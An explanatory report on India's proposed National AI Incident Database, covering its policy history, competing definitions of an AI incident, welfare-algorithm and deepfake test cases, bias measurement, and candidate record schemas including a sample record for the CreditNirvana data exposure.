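# India's proposed National AI Incident Database

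## What the white paper proposes and where the idea came from

The National AI Incident Database is a proposed Indian government register of harms and failures involving artificial intelligence. Aviation and computer security have kept similar registers for decades, and according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), both fields inspired the AI Incident Database, an independent public archive of AI harms. The Indian proposal drew press attention on 23 January 2026, when the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) released a white paper titled "Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework". The PSA, a post then held by Ajay Kumar Sood, advises India's prime minister and cabinet on science and technology.

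The white paper from Sood's office proposes a database for incidents involving AI systems already in use. It would record, classify and analyse safety failures, biased outcomes and security breaches across the country, according to the agency report in Asia Insurance Post. KNN India and Askwiki's *Top Scientific Advisor Urges Govt To Build A National AI Risk Registry* (2026), a repost of an article from the news outlet Inc42, also include misuse. Public bodies, private entities, researchers and civil society organisations would report the incidents.

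The office's model is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It wants the Indian version "adapted to fit India's sectoral realities and governance structures", as quoted by Lokmat Times. India leaves most AI oversight to the regulators of individual industries, so different authorities handle a faulty credit model and a faulty diagnostic tool, and a national database would have to work across all these regulators. The OECD monitor finds incidents in news reports, whereas the Indian database would rely on people and organisations to submit them, so India could borrow the monitor's categories more easily than its method of collecting cases.

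According to Askwiki, the office expects the data to help build a taxonomy of AI risks specific to India, detect systemic trends and emerging threats, target audits and regulatory interventions, and inform revisions to technical and legal controls. A few hundred well-described cases might be enough to build the taxonomy, even with the companies' names removed, but auditors would need those names to know which systems to inspect.

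Elsewhere in the white paper, the office calls for coordinated incident reporting across online platforms to curb deepfakes, along with usage logging and the detection of repeat offenders. This reporting proposal is separate from the national database, though the two are easy to confuse.

The white paper's proposals are not binding. It is the second in a series on AI policy, after one on access to AI infrastructure in December 2025. An official statement carried in IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* describes the series as "explanatory knowledge documents" that support deliberation. The law firm AMLEGALS calls the white paper a policy roadmap. Asia Insurance Post overstates the proposal's status by reporting that a database "will be established". The Inc42 article describes the database as the office's recommendation, which fits the document better.

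### The techno-legal approach and the case against a separate AI law

A techno-legal measure builds a legal requirement into the design of a system, so that the technology carries out the rule. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the fullest official explanation in November 2025, in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* written by one of its committees. The committee's example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, an Indian system that began in finance and uses digital consent tokens to govern the sharing of personal data. Independent Directors Databank (2026) describes the white paper's version as a "law-plus" model, in which technical controls supplement the law.

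Sood's office contrasts this with "command-and-control" enforcement. It advises the government to avoid a standalone AI law for now and to close gaps through sectoral guidelines and targeted amendments. According to Bansal (2026), in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*, the reasoning is that governance has to operate inside AI systems, through controls at each stage of their life, and be anchored in existing legal instruments.

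The committee behind the Guidelines had taken the same position two months earlier and gave examples. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover deepfake impersonation, and the data protection act governs the use of personal data to train models without consent. The committee favoured reviewing and amending any statute that falls short. One candidate is the law against prenatal sex selection, because someone could use an AI model built to analyse radiology images to determine the sex of a foetus.

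This argument has a weak point, which explains much of the interest in a database. The committee concludes that India needs no separate law "given the current assessment of risks", but in the same document it calls for empirical data on the harms AI causes in India so that policymakers can understand the risks. The proposed database would supply the evidence for a judgement the committee has already made provisionally.

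The database would also provide a check on the techno-legal measures. The committee concedes that applying the consent architecture to AI training does little to govern what a model does after training. The Internet Governance Project (2025), commenting on an earlier government report, criticised the assumption that watermarks, platform labels and fact-checking tools would contain AI risks well enough, and doubted that they could deal with bias, misuse and gaps in accountability. The white paper lists biased outcomes and misuse among the things the database should record. If built-in controls fail to prevent them, incident reports are one of the few places where the failure would show.

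The government's position on legislation has since changed. *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025) reported that in December 2025 MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, was still ruling out a standalone law for the time being. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reported that on 9 July 2026 Krishnan said the government would consult stakeholder groups and begin drafting AI regulation. The regulation's form and scope were still undecided in August. A statute could give the database a legal basis, which a white paper cannot, but Krishnan did not promise this in his reported remarks.

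### The bodies involved

Besides the PSA, five bodies recur in the proposals.

- MeitY is the lead ministry for AI.
- The AI Governance Group (AIGG) is the inter-ministerial body that the Guidelines committee proposed to coordinate AI policy, with the PSA in the chair; in April 2026 the government set up such a body under the name AI Governance and Economic Group, as Nadkarni reports.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which MeitY convenes, supplies the AIGG with expertise in law, machine learning, security and public administration.
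- The IndiaAI Safety Institute, part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, has the task of testing AI systems and advising policymakers and industry on their safety.
- The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the national agency that receives reports of cybersecurity incidents.

Press accounts of the white paper are unclear about which of these bodies were new. The Inc42 article reports that the office called for an AI Safety Institute to be formed, but the Guidelines from two months earlier describe the institute as recently established. The coordinating group and its expert committee were still proposals at the time of the white paper. Sood's office wanted the group to address "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes". DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports the same diagnosis in harsher terms: India's ability to govern AI remains fragmented,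 reactive and vulnerable to misuse, and deployment will probably keep outpacing safeguards until they work at scale.

### Earlier versions of the proposal

The white paper restates an idea that was about five years old. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, made a similar recommendation in 2021, as Hindustan Times (2025) noted when the idea resurfaced.

It resurfaced through the PSA. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under the PSA's chairmanship. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the office's task as consulting the ministries and giving "strategic guidance" on AI regulation, and found the government divided: one official who helped to frame AI policy thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. The drafting fell to a subcommittee under Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university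 in Chennai. (Sources disagree on a small point here. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) dates the advisory group to 9 November 2023, while Hindustan Times gives that date for the subcommittee.)

MeitY published the subcommittee's report for comment on 7 January 2025. The subcommittee wanted a database to learn the "actual incidence of AI-related risks in India". It proposed that a technical secretariat inside MeitY set up and run the database, as Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reported. Public-sector organisations would have to report incidents from the start and private ones could choose to, under protocols that protected confidentiality and avoided fault-finding.

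The ministry first allowed about three weeks for comments, until 27 January, but the consultation eventually closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, supported the database but wanted the government to separate AI incidents from cybersecurity incidents, since bias, discrimination and misinformation raise problems of their own. It also asked whether a dedicated AI body, such as the then-proposed AI Safety Institute, might be a better host, and it wanted reporting to be voluntary and without fear of punishment.

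While the ministry reviewed the comments, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecoms department's standards body, separately drafted a standard for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025), published in June 2025, describes it as a standard for recording and classifying AI system failures, unexpected results and harmful automated decisions. The draft covers what a record should contain, which the subcommittee had left largely open.

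MeitY formed a new drafting committee in July 2025, again under Ravindran, to review the feedback and write the Guidelines, which came out on 5 November 2025. The LexisNexis news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls them "a significantly changed revision" of the January text. The Guidelines kept the incident database but changed its design.

The committee mostly added structure. The Guidelines take their main definition of an AI incident from the OECD. They describe a central national system that collects records from local databases, which sector regulators or other authorised bodies could run on a shared schema (a fixed set of fields for every record). They extend the database to classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks. They place groundwork in the short term and an operating database in the medium term, but give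 no years.

The committee dropped two features of the January report. Its text on incident reporting places no duty on public bodies to report, and instead says organisations "should be encouraged" to do so. It also omits the secretariat in MeitY, and the functions it lists for the AIGG, the expert committee and the Safety Institute do not include running the database. DSCI got the voluntary reporting it had asked for, though its submission may not have been the reason. It got less of the separation from cybersecurity that it wanted, because the committee wants CERT-In's existing reporting channels to help monitor weaknesses in AI systems.

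The white paper adds little to the earlier design. It names the OECD monitor as a model for the database, where the committee had cited the OECD for a definition, and it describes uses for the data. The list of reporters also changed. The white paper names researchers and civil society organisations, which the Guidelines don't mention as reporters. The Guidelines do invite reports from sector regulators and individuals, who are missing from the white paper's list as given in press accounts. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system could therefore report it directly under the Guidelines, but might need an organisation to report it under the white paper's list.

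### The same people in several documents

A fairly small group of people wrote the documents that discuss the database, so its repeated appearance doesn't necessarily reflect a broad consensus. Ravindran led the 2023 subcommittee and chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines. He and Geetha Raju also wrote *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, an October 2025 discussion paper from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, which Ravindran heads. He took part in the paper's launch at the institute, according to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*. Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma were members of both the 2023 subcommittee and the Guidelines committee.

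Avinash Agarwal, a deputy director general in the telecoms department, also sat on the Guidelines committee. In its notes on incident reporting, the committee cited the CeRAI paper, which had not yet come out, and a 2024 conference paper by Agarwal and Manisha Nene on standardising AI incident reports. Two of the committee's members had therefore written the specialist literature it drew on. A different Agarwal co-wrote the white paper, which the Indian Institute of Science's *Other Publications* credits to A. Jain, K. Thakur and T. Agarwal. The PSA links the government documents, having chaired the 2023 advisory group, written the preface to the Guidelines and released the white paper.

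Such overlap is common in a young policy field. Because of it, the CeRAI paper is probably the best available guide to what the Guidelines' chairman had in mind where the Guidelines are brief, although it is a university discussion paper with no official standing. The proposal has been repeated since 2023, but that is weak evidence of support outside this group. DSCI's submission is stronger evidence, since it came from industry and backed the database while disputing how the government should build it.

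## What would count as an AI incident

KNN India lists four kinds of event from the white paper, without definitions: safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and misuse. These labels don't clearly cover every case. For example, a welfare system might confuse two people with similar names, causing one of them to lose a pension. This involves no misuse or security breach, it is a biased outcome only if such mix-ups affect some groups more than others, and "safety failure" is a poor fit. Whoever screens the reports would need a more precise test. Possible tests appear in an OECD paper, the Guidelines (which contain two) and the CeRAI paper, but they classify some fairly ordinary cases differently.

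### The OECD's definitions

The OECD's wording matters most, because the Guidelines borrow it and Sood's office wants to model the database on the OECD monitor. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate events that caused harm from events that could have. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which AI led to harm, directly or indirectly. The cause can be the development of a system, its use or a malfunction. The harm has to be of at least one of these kinds:

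- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is a similar event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or serious harm under one of the other headings. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Each country can decide what "serious" means. Many small incidents can add up to a serious one.

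According to the notes attached to the definitions, "use" includes deliberate misuse, financial loss counts as harm to property, psychological harm counts as harm to health, and near misses are hazards. Perset and Aranda also leave each country free to choose which incidents and hazards to address, so India could adopt the definitions in full and still decline to collect reports of hazards.

### Two definitions in the Guidelines

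MeitY's committee gives a shortened version of the OECD's definition of an AI incident in its passage on incident reporting. An AI system must have led to a specific harm, and the committee lists the same broad kinds of harm as the OECD. It leaves out the OECD's notes and doesn't define a hazard.

The glossary at the back defines an AI incident differently, as an event in which a system malfunctions, produces unintended outcomes or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm or violating legal rights". Because potential harm is enough, this definition covers much of what the OECD would call a hazard. It is narrower in another respect, because something has to go wrong with the system itself. If a criminal clones a voice with a tool that works as designed, that is arguably not an AI incident. This exclusion is odd, because the committee put malicious use at the top of its list of AI risks,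 with deepfakes as the leading example.

The word "unpredictably" in the glossary's definition is also a problem, because the Guidelines elsewhere describe AI systems as inherently probabilistic and liable to produce unexpected outcomes despite reasonable precautions. Read literally, the definition would count any chatbot answer that cites a non-existent court case as an incident, provided someone might have relied on it.

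The committee doesn't explain the discrepancy. The main text is probably the better guide to its intentions, because it contains the proposal for the database. But a company that didn't want to report a fraud, or a hospital that didn't want to report a near miss, could justify its decision by citing whichever passage of the document excludes that kind of incident.

### The CeRAI paper's longer definition

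In the CeRAI paper, Raju and Ravindran expand the OECD's wording to nine kinds of harm. Three of them change the scope, and the other six mostly separate harms that the OECD groups together: physical harm, financial loss, reputational damage, psychological harm, disruption of critical infrastructure and environmental harm.

Raju and Ravindran refer to rights under India's constitution and obligations under national law and policy, where the OECD refers to human rights. Their examples include equality, non-discrimination, privacy and fair access to education, work and, in certain cases, public assistance. An Indian regulator would find this wording easier to apply than a general reference to human rights, and it explicitly covers welfare systems.

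Another category is national security, which covers help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and information warfare. Raju and Ravindran also include "anti-state activity" and "societal instability", terms that give whoever classifies the reports a lot of discretion. On a broad reading, they might cover an AI-generated satire of a minister.

The last is a mixed group that the paper labels "AI-enabled harms or cyber incidents". It includes malfunctions, failures, unforeseen behaviour, discriminatory outcomes, deepfakes and misinformation. Several of these are causes of harm rather than harms, so a malfunction can count as an incident even if it hurts nobody. This blurs a line that the authors draw in their glossary, where a near miss is an event that could have led to an AI incident. (The glossary also has its own definition of an incident, with six kinds of harm instead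 of nine. Their definition of an AI disaster closely follows the OECD's.)

Raju and Ravindran also want to know which part of the system was at fault. They list eight possible sources:

- data;
- models;
- development tools and frameworks;
- computing infrastructure;
- deployment systems, such as user interfaces;
- governance systems, such as monitoring and audit;
- end users, including their intentions and their understanding of AI;
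- any departure from what the system was meant to do.

The definition also lists fourteen failures of responsible AI, including unfairness, poor reliability and misuse, at least one of which should lie behind the incident. Because it counts end users as a component, it covers fraud and other misuse whether or not the software malfunctioned. But outsiders can rarely tell whether bad data or a bad model produced a wrong decision. If the database applied this part of the definition strictly, someone would have to investigate an event before it could count as an incident. It would work better as a question for analysts to answer after a report arrives.

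### Three test cases

Suppose a clerk transfers money to a fraudster after a video call with a deepfake of the company's director. Under the OECD's notes this is clearly an incident, because misuse counts as use and financial loss counts as harm to property. It is also an incident under the main text of the Guidelines if "damage to property" has its OECD meaning. The glossary probably excludes it, because the deepfake tool worked as its makers intended. Raju and Ravindran include it both as financial harm and as a deepfake. If the clerk had become suspicious and hung up, the OECD would class the call as a hazard.

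If an AI tool misses a tumour on a chest scan, but a radiologist spots the tumour before anyone decides on treatment, the OECD would class this as a near miss and therefore a hazard. The main text of the Guidelines would not cover it, because no harm followed, but the glossary would count it as an incident. The CeRAI paper's definition of a near miss fits the case, but the paper also supports calling it an incident if the malfunction itself counts.

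The third case, a welfare system that excludes eligible people, has occurred in Telangana, a southern state with more than 30 million residents. The state uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for subsidised food and other benefits. Owning a car, for example, makes a family ineligible, so the system searches up to 30 government databases for disqualifying facts about an applicant. It began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police and served most of the state's welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera.

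The databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) described how this technique, called entity resolution, generally works. The software first discards pairs of records that clearly don't match and groups those that might. It then scores the similarity of each remaining pair, using details such as name, address and date of birth, and finally clusters the records it treats as one person. Somebody has to choose the score at which two records count as a match. Lowering this threshold identifies more of the people who really do own a car, but also makes the system confuse more strangers with each other. Amnesty International argued that a state which has to justify the cost of such a system has an incentive to catch more apparent fraud, to the detriment of eligible families.

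Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her food card in 2016. In 2021, officials rejected her application to renew it because her husband supposedly owned a car. The Samagra Vedika algorithm had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. When she traced the real owner, officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error but refused her again, citing income, which the reporters found was also wrong.

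It is harder to say how many families had the same experience. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards from 2014 to 2019, but the system arrived two years into that period. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the number of cancelled cards at 2.1 million, compared with 1.9 million in the Pulitzer Center's account. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 applications for re-verification and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%.

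The Pulitzer Center compared that rate with the state's claim that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. Families with a good case were also more likely to apply, and those who had moved or given up aren't counted. Even so, 15,471 approvals are good evidence that thousands of eligible families had lost their food cards. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, disputed the criticism, saying that the earlier in-person checks had led to corruption and that departments had found the new system highly accurate.

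This is an incident under all the definitions, though the glossary leaves an operator some room to argue. Telangana's officials could overrule the algorithm if they gave reasons, so a human formally made each decision, but the OECD definition includes harm that AI causes indirectly. The harm is also clear, since Deccan Herald describes the rations as a statutory right. Under the glossary, the case depends on whether these were "unintended outcomes". An operator could argue that it expected some false matches because any matching threshold produces them, but that argument is weak because nobody intended to cut off Bee's rice.

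| Definition | Deepfake fraud | Wrongful welfare exclusion | Medical error caught before treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | Incident | Incident | Hazard |
| Guidelines, main text | Incident | Incident | Not an incident |
| Guidelines, glossary | Probably not an incident | Incident, if false matches count as unintended | Incident |
| CeRAI paper | Incident | Incident | Near miss, or incident if the malfunction itself counts |

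The disagreement over the medical case has the largest practical consequences. A tool that misses a tumour in one hospital may miss another in a hospital where the radiologist has less time to catch the error, and Sood's office wants the database to detect emerging threats. The argument against collecting near misses is that hospitals could file a great many trivial errors. A fairly easy solution is to accept both kinds of report but label them separately using the OECD's two terms, so that near misses don't inflate the count of actual harms. Raju and Ravindran's draft reporting form already includes "near miss" as an option.

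None of the definitions fully settles which failures are AI failures. The Guidelines define AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and Samagra Vedika's machine-learning matcher seems to qualify. Other cases will be less clear. The Reporters' Collective's *AI Series* reports that the state of Haryana used a family database and algorithms to verify welfare recipients, and that thousands of people lost their pensions because the database wrongly listed them as dead. If a clerk had recorded a death by mistake and a simple lookup had stopped the payment, the pensioner would have lost just as much, but the case might fall outside an AI database.

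### Why bias is the hardest thing to log

Bismillah Bee could tell that the decision was wrong because she knew her family had no car. Victims of bias often have no such evidence. The Guidelines' glossary defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some people or groups compared with others, and a person who sees only one decision can't make that comparison.

Suppose a system screens 10,000 eligible people from each of two communities and wrongly rejects 400 in the first and 800 in the second. At the first community's error rate, it would still have wrongly rejected 400 people in the second, so the bias accounts for the other 400. The individual files may not show which people those are. There may also be no date to enter, because the disparity could have begun with the training data, a new threshold or the addition of another database, and it continues with every decision.

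The OECD's definition can cover bias, because it allows an incident to be a "circumstance" or a series of events, and Raju and Ravindran keep that phrase. The definition in the Guidelines' glossary fits bias worst because it requires "an event".

To establish bias, investigators need records of decisions about everyone, including people who never complained. Each record needs to include the person's group, the system's decision and an independent check of whether the person qualified. Investigators can then compare how often the system rejects eligible people in each group, and test other explanations for any difference, such as worse record-keeping in one district. Telangana's field checks provided the independent check for 205,734 applications, but the published reporting gives only one overall approval rate, with no breakdown by religion, caste or language.

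Auditors who can't get such records can sometimes test the software directly. Amnesty International spent a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika. It planned to feed fabricated records into EntityMatch, the general-purpose product the system is based on, and study the results, but the audit failed because the software cost too much. The same method could show whether names common in one community produce more false matches than names common in another. Amnesty International wrote that researchers would ideally have the data, the documentation and the code. Telangana had refused to give reporters the source code, saying that Posidex Technologies, the company that developed the system, had rights over it.

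Investigators also have to decide which groups to compare, and the Indian documents are patchy on this. For discrimination by AI hiring tools, MeitY's committee lists laws on disability, transgender people, wages and atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official terms for historically disadvantaged caste and tribal communities. The list is only illustrative, but it includes no law specifically on religious, linguistic or regional discrimination. The CeRAI paper's entry on discrimination names religion, language and gender but omits caste and region, perhaps because the paper adapts its categories from international ones. It does allow for "other protected groups", but it would be strange for an Indian database to leave caste to a residual category, especially as many Indian surnames indicate caste and software that matches people by name could treat castes differently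 without holding any caste data.

Language and region matter for a similar reason. Amnesty International pointed out that officials in Telangana may record the same name in many ways because the state has many languages and dialects. Errors could therefore be more common among people whose names officials spell least consistently.

Telangana issues food cards to the oldest woman in each family, so a count of cancelled cards by the holder's gender would show almost only women, regardless of how the algorithm treated them. A fair gender comparison would have to look at households, for instance by comparing families headed by widows with families headed by couples.

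Few individuals could do this sort of analysis, so the white paper's plan to accept reports from researchers and civil society organisations is better for reporting bias than a system built around personal complaints. But those organisations will have little to submit unless operators share their decision records.

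## What a record would contain

The Guidelines call for a "standard schema" that every local database would share, but they don't list its fields. The fields limit what anyone can learn from the data later. If the record of a wrongful welfare decision has no space for the applicant's district or language, analysts can't use the database to check for regional or linguistic bias.

India could draw on three existing designs: the OECD's 2025 common reporting framework, a standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), and the form and taxonomies attached to the CeRAI paper. The committee has links to all three. Ravindran co-wrote the CeRAI paper, Agarwal works at TEC, and the OECD paper acknowledges contributions from Abhishek Singh, a MeitY official who later sat on the committee.

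### Incompatible records in existing databases

Part of the case for a standard set of fields comes from Agarwal and Nene (2025). In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, they compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a public archive that also covers controversies over algorithms and automation. They submitted an incident to each archive, then downloaded the data and compared its structure.

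In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905, but the two shared only six fields: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the system's developer and its deployer (the organisation using it). The AI Incident Database recorded which people were harmed, such as patients or minority groups, but had no field for the country. AIAAIC recorded the country and the sector, but didn't identify the harmed groups in the same way. Someone studying harm to Indian patients would therefore find the patients identified in one archive and the country in the other. Agarwal and Nene also found it hard to judge an incident's severity from either archive.

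They also had doubts about classification. Of six AIAAIC entries they examined, they thought three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. Two were about companies that trained AI models on other people's material, and the third was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. Six entries are too few to show how common the problem is. The comparison of fields is stronger evidence because it covers each archive's structure and doesn't depend on a sample.

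Agarwal and Nene identified nine gaps and made a recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations concern fields and classification:

- standard taxonomies of incidents and harms, based on domain, severity, root cause and effect on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
- regular audits to find misreported or misclassified incidents;
- a standard database structure, with enough detail for analysis.

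The other six gaps are weak incentives to report, a small pool of reporters, poor data sharing, thin coverage of critical infrastructure, thin coverage of developing countries, and low awareness. The audits are the least obvious of the three recommendations and perhaps the most useful, because a shared list of harms doesn't help much if one reviewer files a wrongly refused loan under "economic" and another under "human rights".

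### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD's framework is the most complete of the three designs. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal on product recalls and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 others to cover details those ten missed. The 29 criteria fall into eight groups, and seven of the criteria are mandatory.

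- Incident metadata: title\*, description\*, how the AI system relates to the incident\*, information about the submitter\*, supporting material\*, date, country, name and version of the system, and the organisations that developed or deployed it.
- Harm: severity\*, type\*, quantity, and any unintended or wrongful use of the system.
- People and planet: affected groups, effects on human rights, and the AI principles at stake, such as fairness or privacy.
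- Economic context: industry, business function, links to critical infrastructure, and breadth of deployment.
- Data and input: any link to the training data.
- AI model: any link to the model, the rights to use it, and any interaction between several AI systems.
- Task and output: what the system does and how far it acts without a human.
- Other information: action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, and anything else.

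Some answers are free text. For others, the submitter ticks boxes or chooses from a list, which makes records easier to compare. Severity, for instance, has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

The optional criteria include the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it. Perset and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to report, and a member of the public often won't know these things. Bismillah Bee could have named the office that refused her food card, but probably not the software. But a record without the system's name is of little use for the audits that Sood's office has in mind. The framework lets governments make more criteria mandatory, so India could require the system's name from organisations and leave it optional for individuals.

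The most valuable mandatory criterion is probably the one on how the AI system relates to the incident. Perset and colleagues offer six possible links, three direct and three indirect:

| Link | OECD's example |
| --- | --- |
| Direct cause | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | A traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | A fraud detection system doesn't flag suspicious transactions |
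| Overreliance or intentional misuse | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool |
| Human error | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with the law | A system violates data protection rules |

A submitter can select several links. In Bee's case, the false match between her husband and a car owner would be a direct cause. The officials' reliance on the match without checking it would count as overreliance, and a badly chosen matching threshold, if that caused the error, would count as human error. A record with all these links would be more informative than one that listed only the algorithm's error, and each link suggests a different remedy.

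The framework would need changes for use inside India. Its only location field is the country, which would be the same in nearly every Indian record. The affected groups it lists are consumers, children, workers, trade unions, businesses, government, civil society and the general public. Caste, religion, language, gender and disability could appear only under "other" or in free text. Searching a few thousand free-text answers for evidence of bias would be slow, and many submitters wouldn't think to mention these details.

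### The telecom standard

TEC's standard, numbered TEC 57090:2025, is no longer a draft. *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) reported its release in December 2025. The Department of Telecommunications (2026) notified it under the Telecommunications Act of 2023 on 17 April 2026, and it took effect a week later, when the official gazette published the notification. Its title refers to an AI incident database in "Telecommunications and Critical Digital Infrastructure".

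This gives the telecom standard a firmer official status in India than the OECD framework or the CeRAI paper. The department notified it as a standard for telecommunication equipment but didn't specify who must keep an incident database or send reports to one, so the notification doesn't require telecom companies to report AI incidents.

The draft standard included fields for the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, a January 2025 paper co-written by a TEC official, gives the clearest view of the thinking behind the taxonomy. It has almost the same title as the standard and proposes new fields for severity, causes and harms. The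 paper came out before the draft standard, so the final fields may differ.

TEC planned to extend the standard to other sectors and to promote it abroad through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. ITU now has a related draft recommendation for a machine-readable schema covering AI incidents in cable networks, and India submitted a proposed revision to it in June 2026 (Department of Telecommunications, *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC*, 2026).

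The failures listed in the ITU draft show why a schema built for one industry is hard to extend to others. They include poor service quality, wrongly personalised services, gaps in accessibility, bias, and weaknesses in the systems that restrict access to paid content. Bias matters in almost any sector, but a hospital has no use for a field on paid content. A national schema would probably need a short set of common fields, to which each sector regulator could add its own.

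### The CeRAI form and taxonomies

Four of the CeRAI paper's eight annexes deal with what a record would contain: a reporting form, a taxonomy of AI risks, a taxonomy of AI harms, and a method for classifying the component at fault. Raju and Ravindran separate risk from harm because risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences, whereas harm has already happened. For example, a hospital could report a delayed diagnosis as a harm, and an analyst could then record the risk that the same tool will fail at other hospitals.

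CeRAI proposes sorting risks and harms by type, severity, scope, source and pathway (how the harm came about). The classification would also account for language, culture and social setting, which the OECD's list mostly leaves out. Whoever manages the incidents would check the facts, preserve the evidence and a record of its origin, and anonymise the data.

They also recommend a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use, called "Public Sector AI Watch", which would make records easier to complete. Someone refused a benefit could name the scheme, and the database's staff could look up the software in the register.

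The drawback of the CeRAI design is its number of categories. Even if each record had only one of the paper's nine kinds of harm, one of its eight sources of fault and one of its fourteen failures of responsible AI, there would be 1,008 possible combinations. A database with a few hundred records would leave most of them empty, and analysts would have to merge categories before they could see any pattern.

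| | OECD framework | Telecom standard, as drafted | CeRAI paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | Name, version, developer, deployer, task, autonomy | AI application involved | Component at fault, from eight sources |
| Cause | Six possible links to the incident, plus any role of the training data or model | Cause | Failure of responsible AI, from fourteen; pathway of the harm |
| Harm | Seven named types, five levels of severity, quantity | Severity | Nine types; severity and scope |
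| Place and people | Country, industry, affected groups | Location, affected sector | Language, culture and social setting |

The OECD's criteria are the most practical basis for a record, especially as Sood's office already wants to follow the OECD monitor. India could add the state, district and language, along with the caste, religion and gender of the people affected if they agree to share these details.

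### A sample record: the CreditNirvana exposure

CreditNirvana is an Indian company whose AI platform collects debts for lenders. The platform decides the next step on a borrower's account, can carry it out itself, and runs a call centre staffed by AI agents. On 18 November 2026, WIRED reported that a security researcher, Eaton Zveare, had found two flaws in the platform. Together they exposed 6.6 million accounts and about 315,000 call recordings, according to the summary of the report in Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts* (2026), an entry in an online register of AI incidents.

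The exposed data included credit reports, identity cards, legal documents, emails, texts and call transcripts. CERT-In rated one flaw as high severity and the other as critical. CreditNirvana fixed both on 2 June 2026, the day it learned of them, according to *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026). Neither CreditNirvana nor its owner, the financial technology company Perfios, responded to WIRED's requests for comment.

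The table below applies the OECD's criteria to the case, with asterisks again marking the mandatory ones. The lenders may hold some of the missing information, because CreditNirvana states in its privacy notice that it handles borrowers' data and call records on the lenders' behalf.

| Criterion | What public sources provide | What only the company or its clients could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title and description\* | Exposure of 6.6 million accounts and about 315,000 call recordings | Internal account of how the flaws arose |
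| Link to the AI system\* | A matter of judgement | Whether the AI agents had any part in the flaws |
| Submitter\* | Zveare could report it as the researcher who found the flaws | – |
| Supporting material\* | Zveare's write-up and WIRED's report | Access logs |
| Severity\* | Hazard or incident, depending on whether exposure counts as harm | Evidence of any misuse |
| Type of harm\* | Human or fundamental rights (privacy) | Any financial or psychological harm known to the company |
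| Date of first occurrence | Unknown; the flaws may have existed for years | Date when each flaw entered the software |
| Country | India | – |
| System and version | CreditNirvana's platform and its AI call centre | Versions affected |
| Developer and deployers | CreditNirvana; three prominent Indian financial firms | Full list of affected clients |
| Quantity of harm | 6.6 million accounts | Number of people, and how many had identity documents exposed |
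| Affected groups | Borrowers and lenders | Breakdown by state or language |
| Level of autonomy | High by design | Share of decisions that staff reviewed at the time |
| Action taken | Both flaws fixed on 2 June 2026 | Other steps, such as notifying borrowers |

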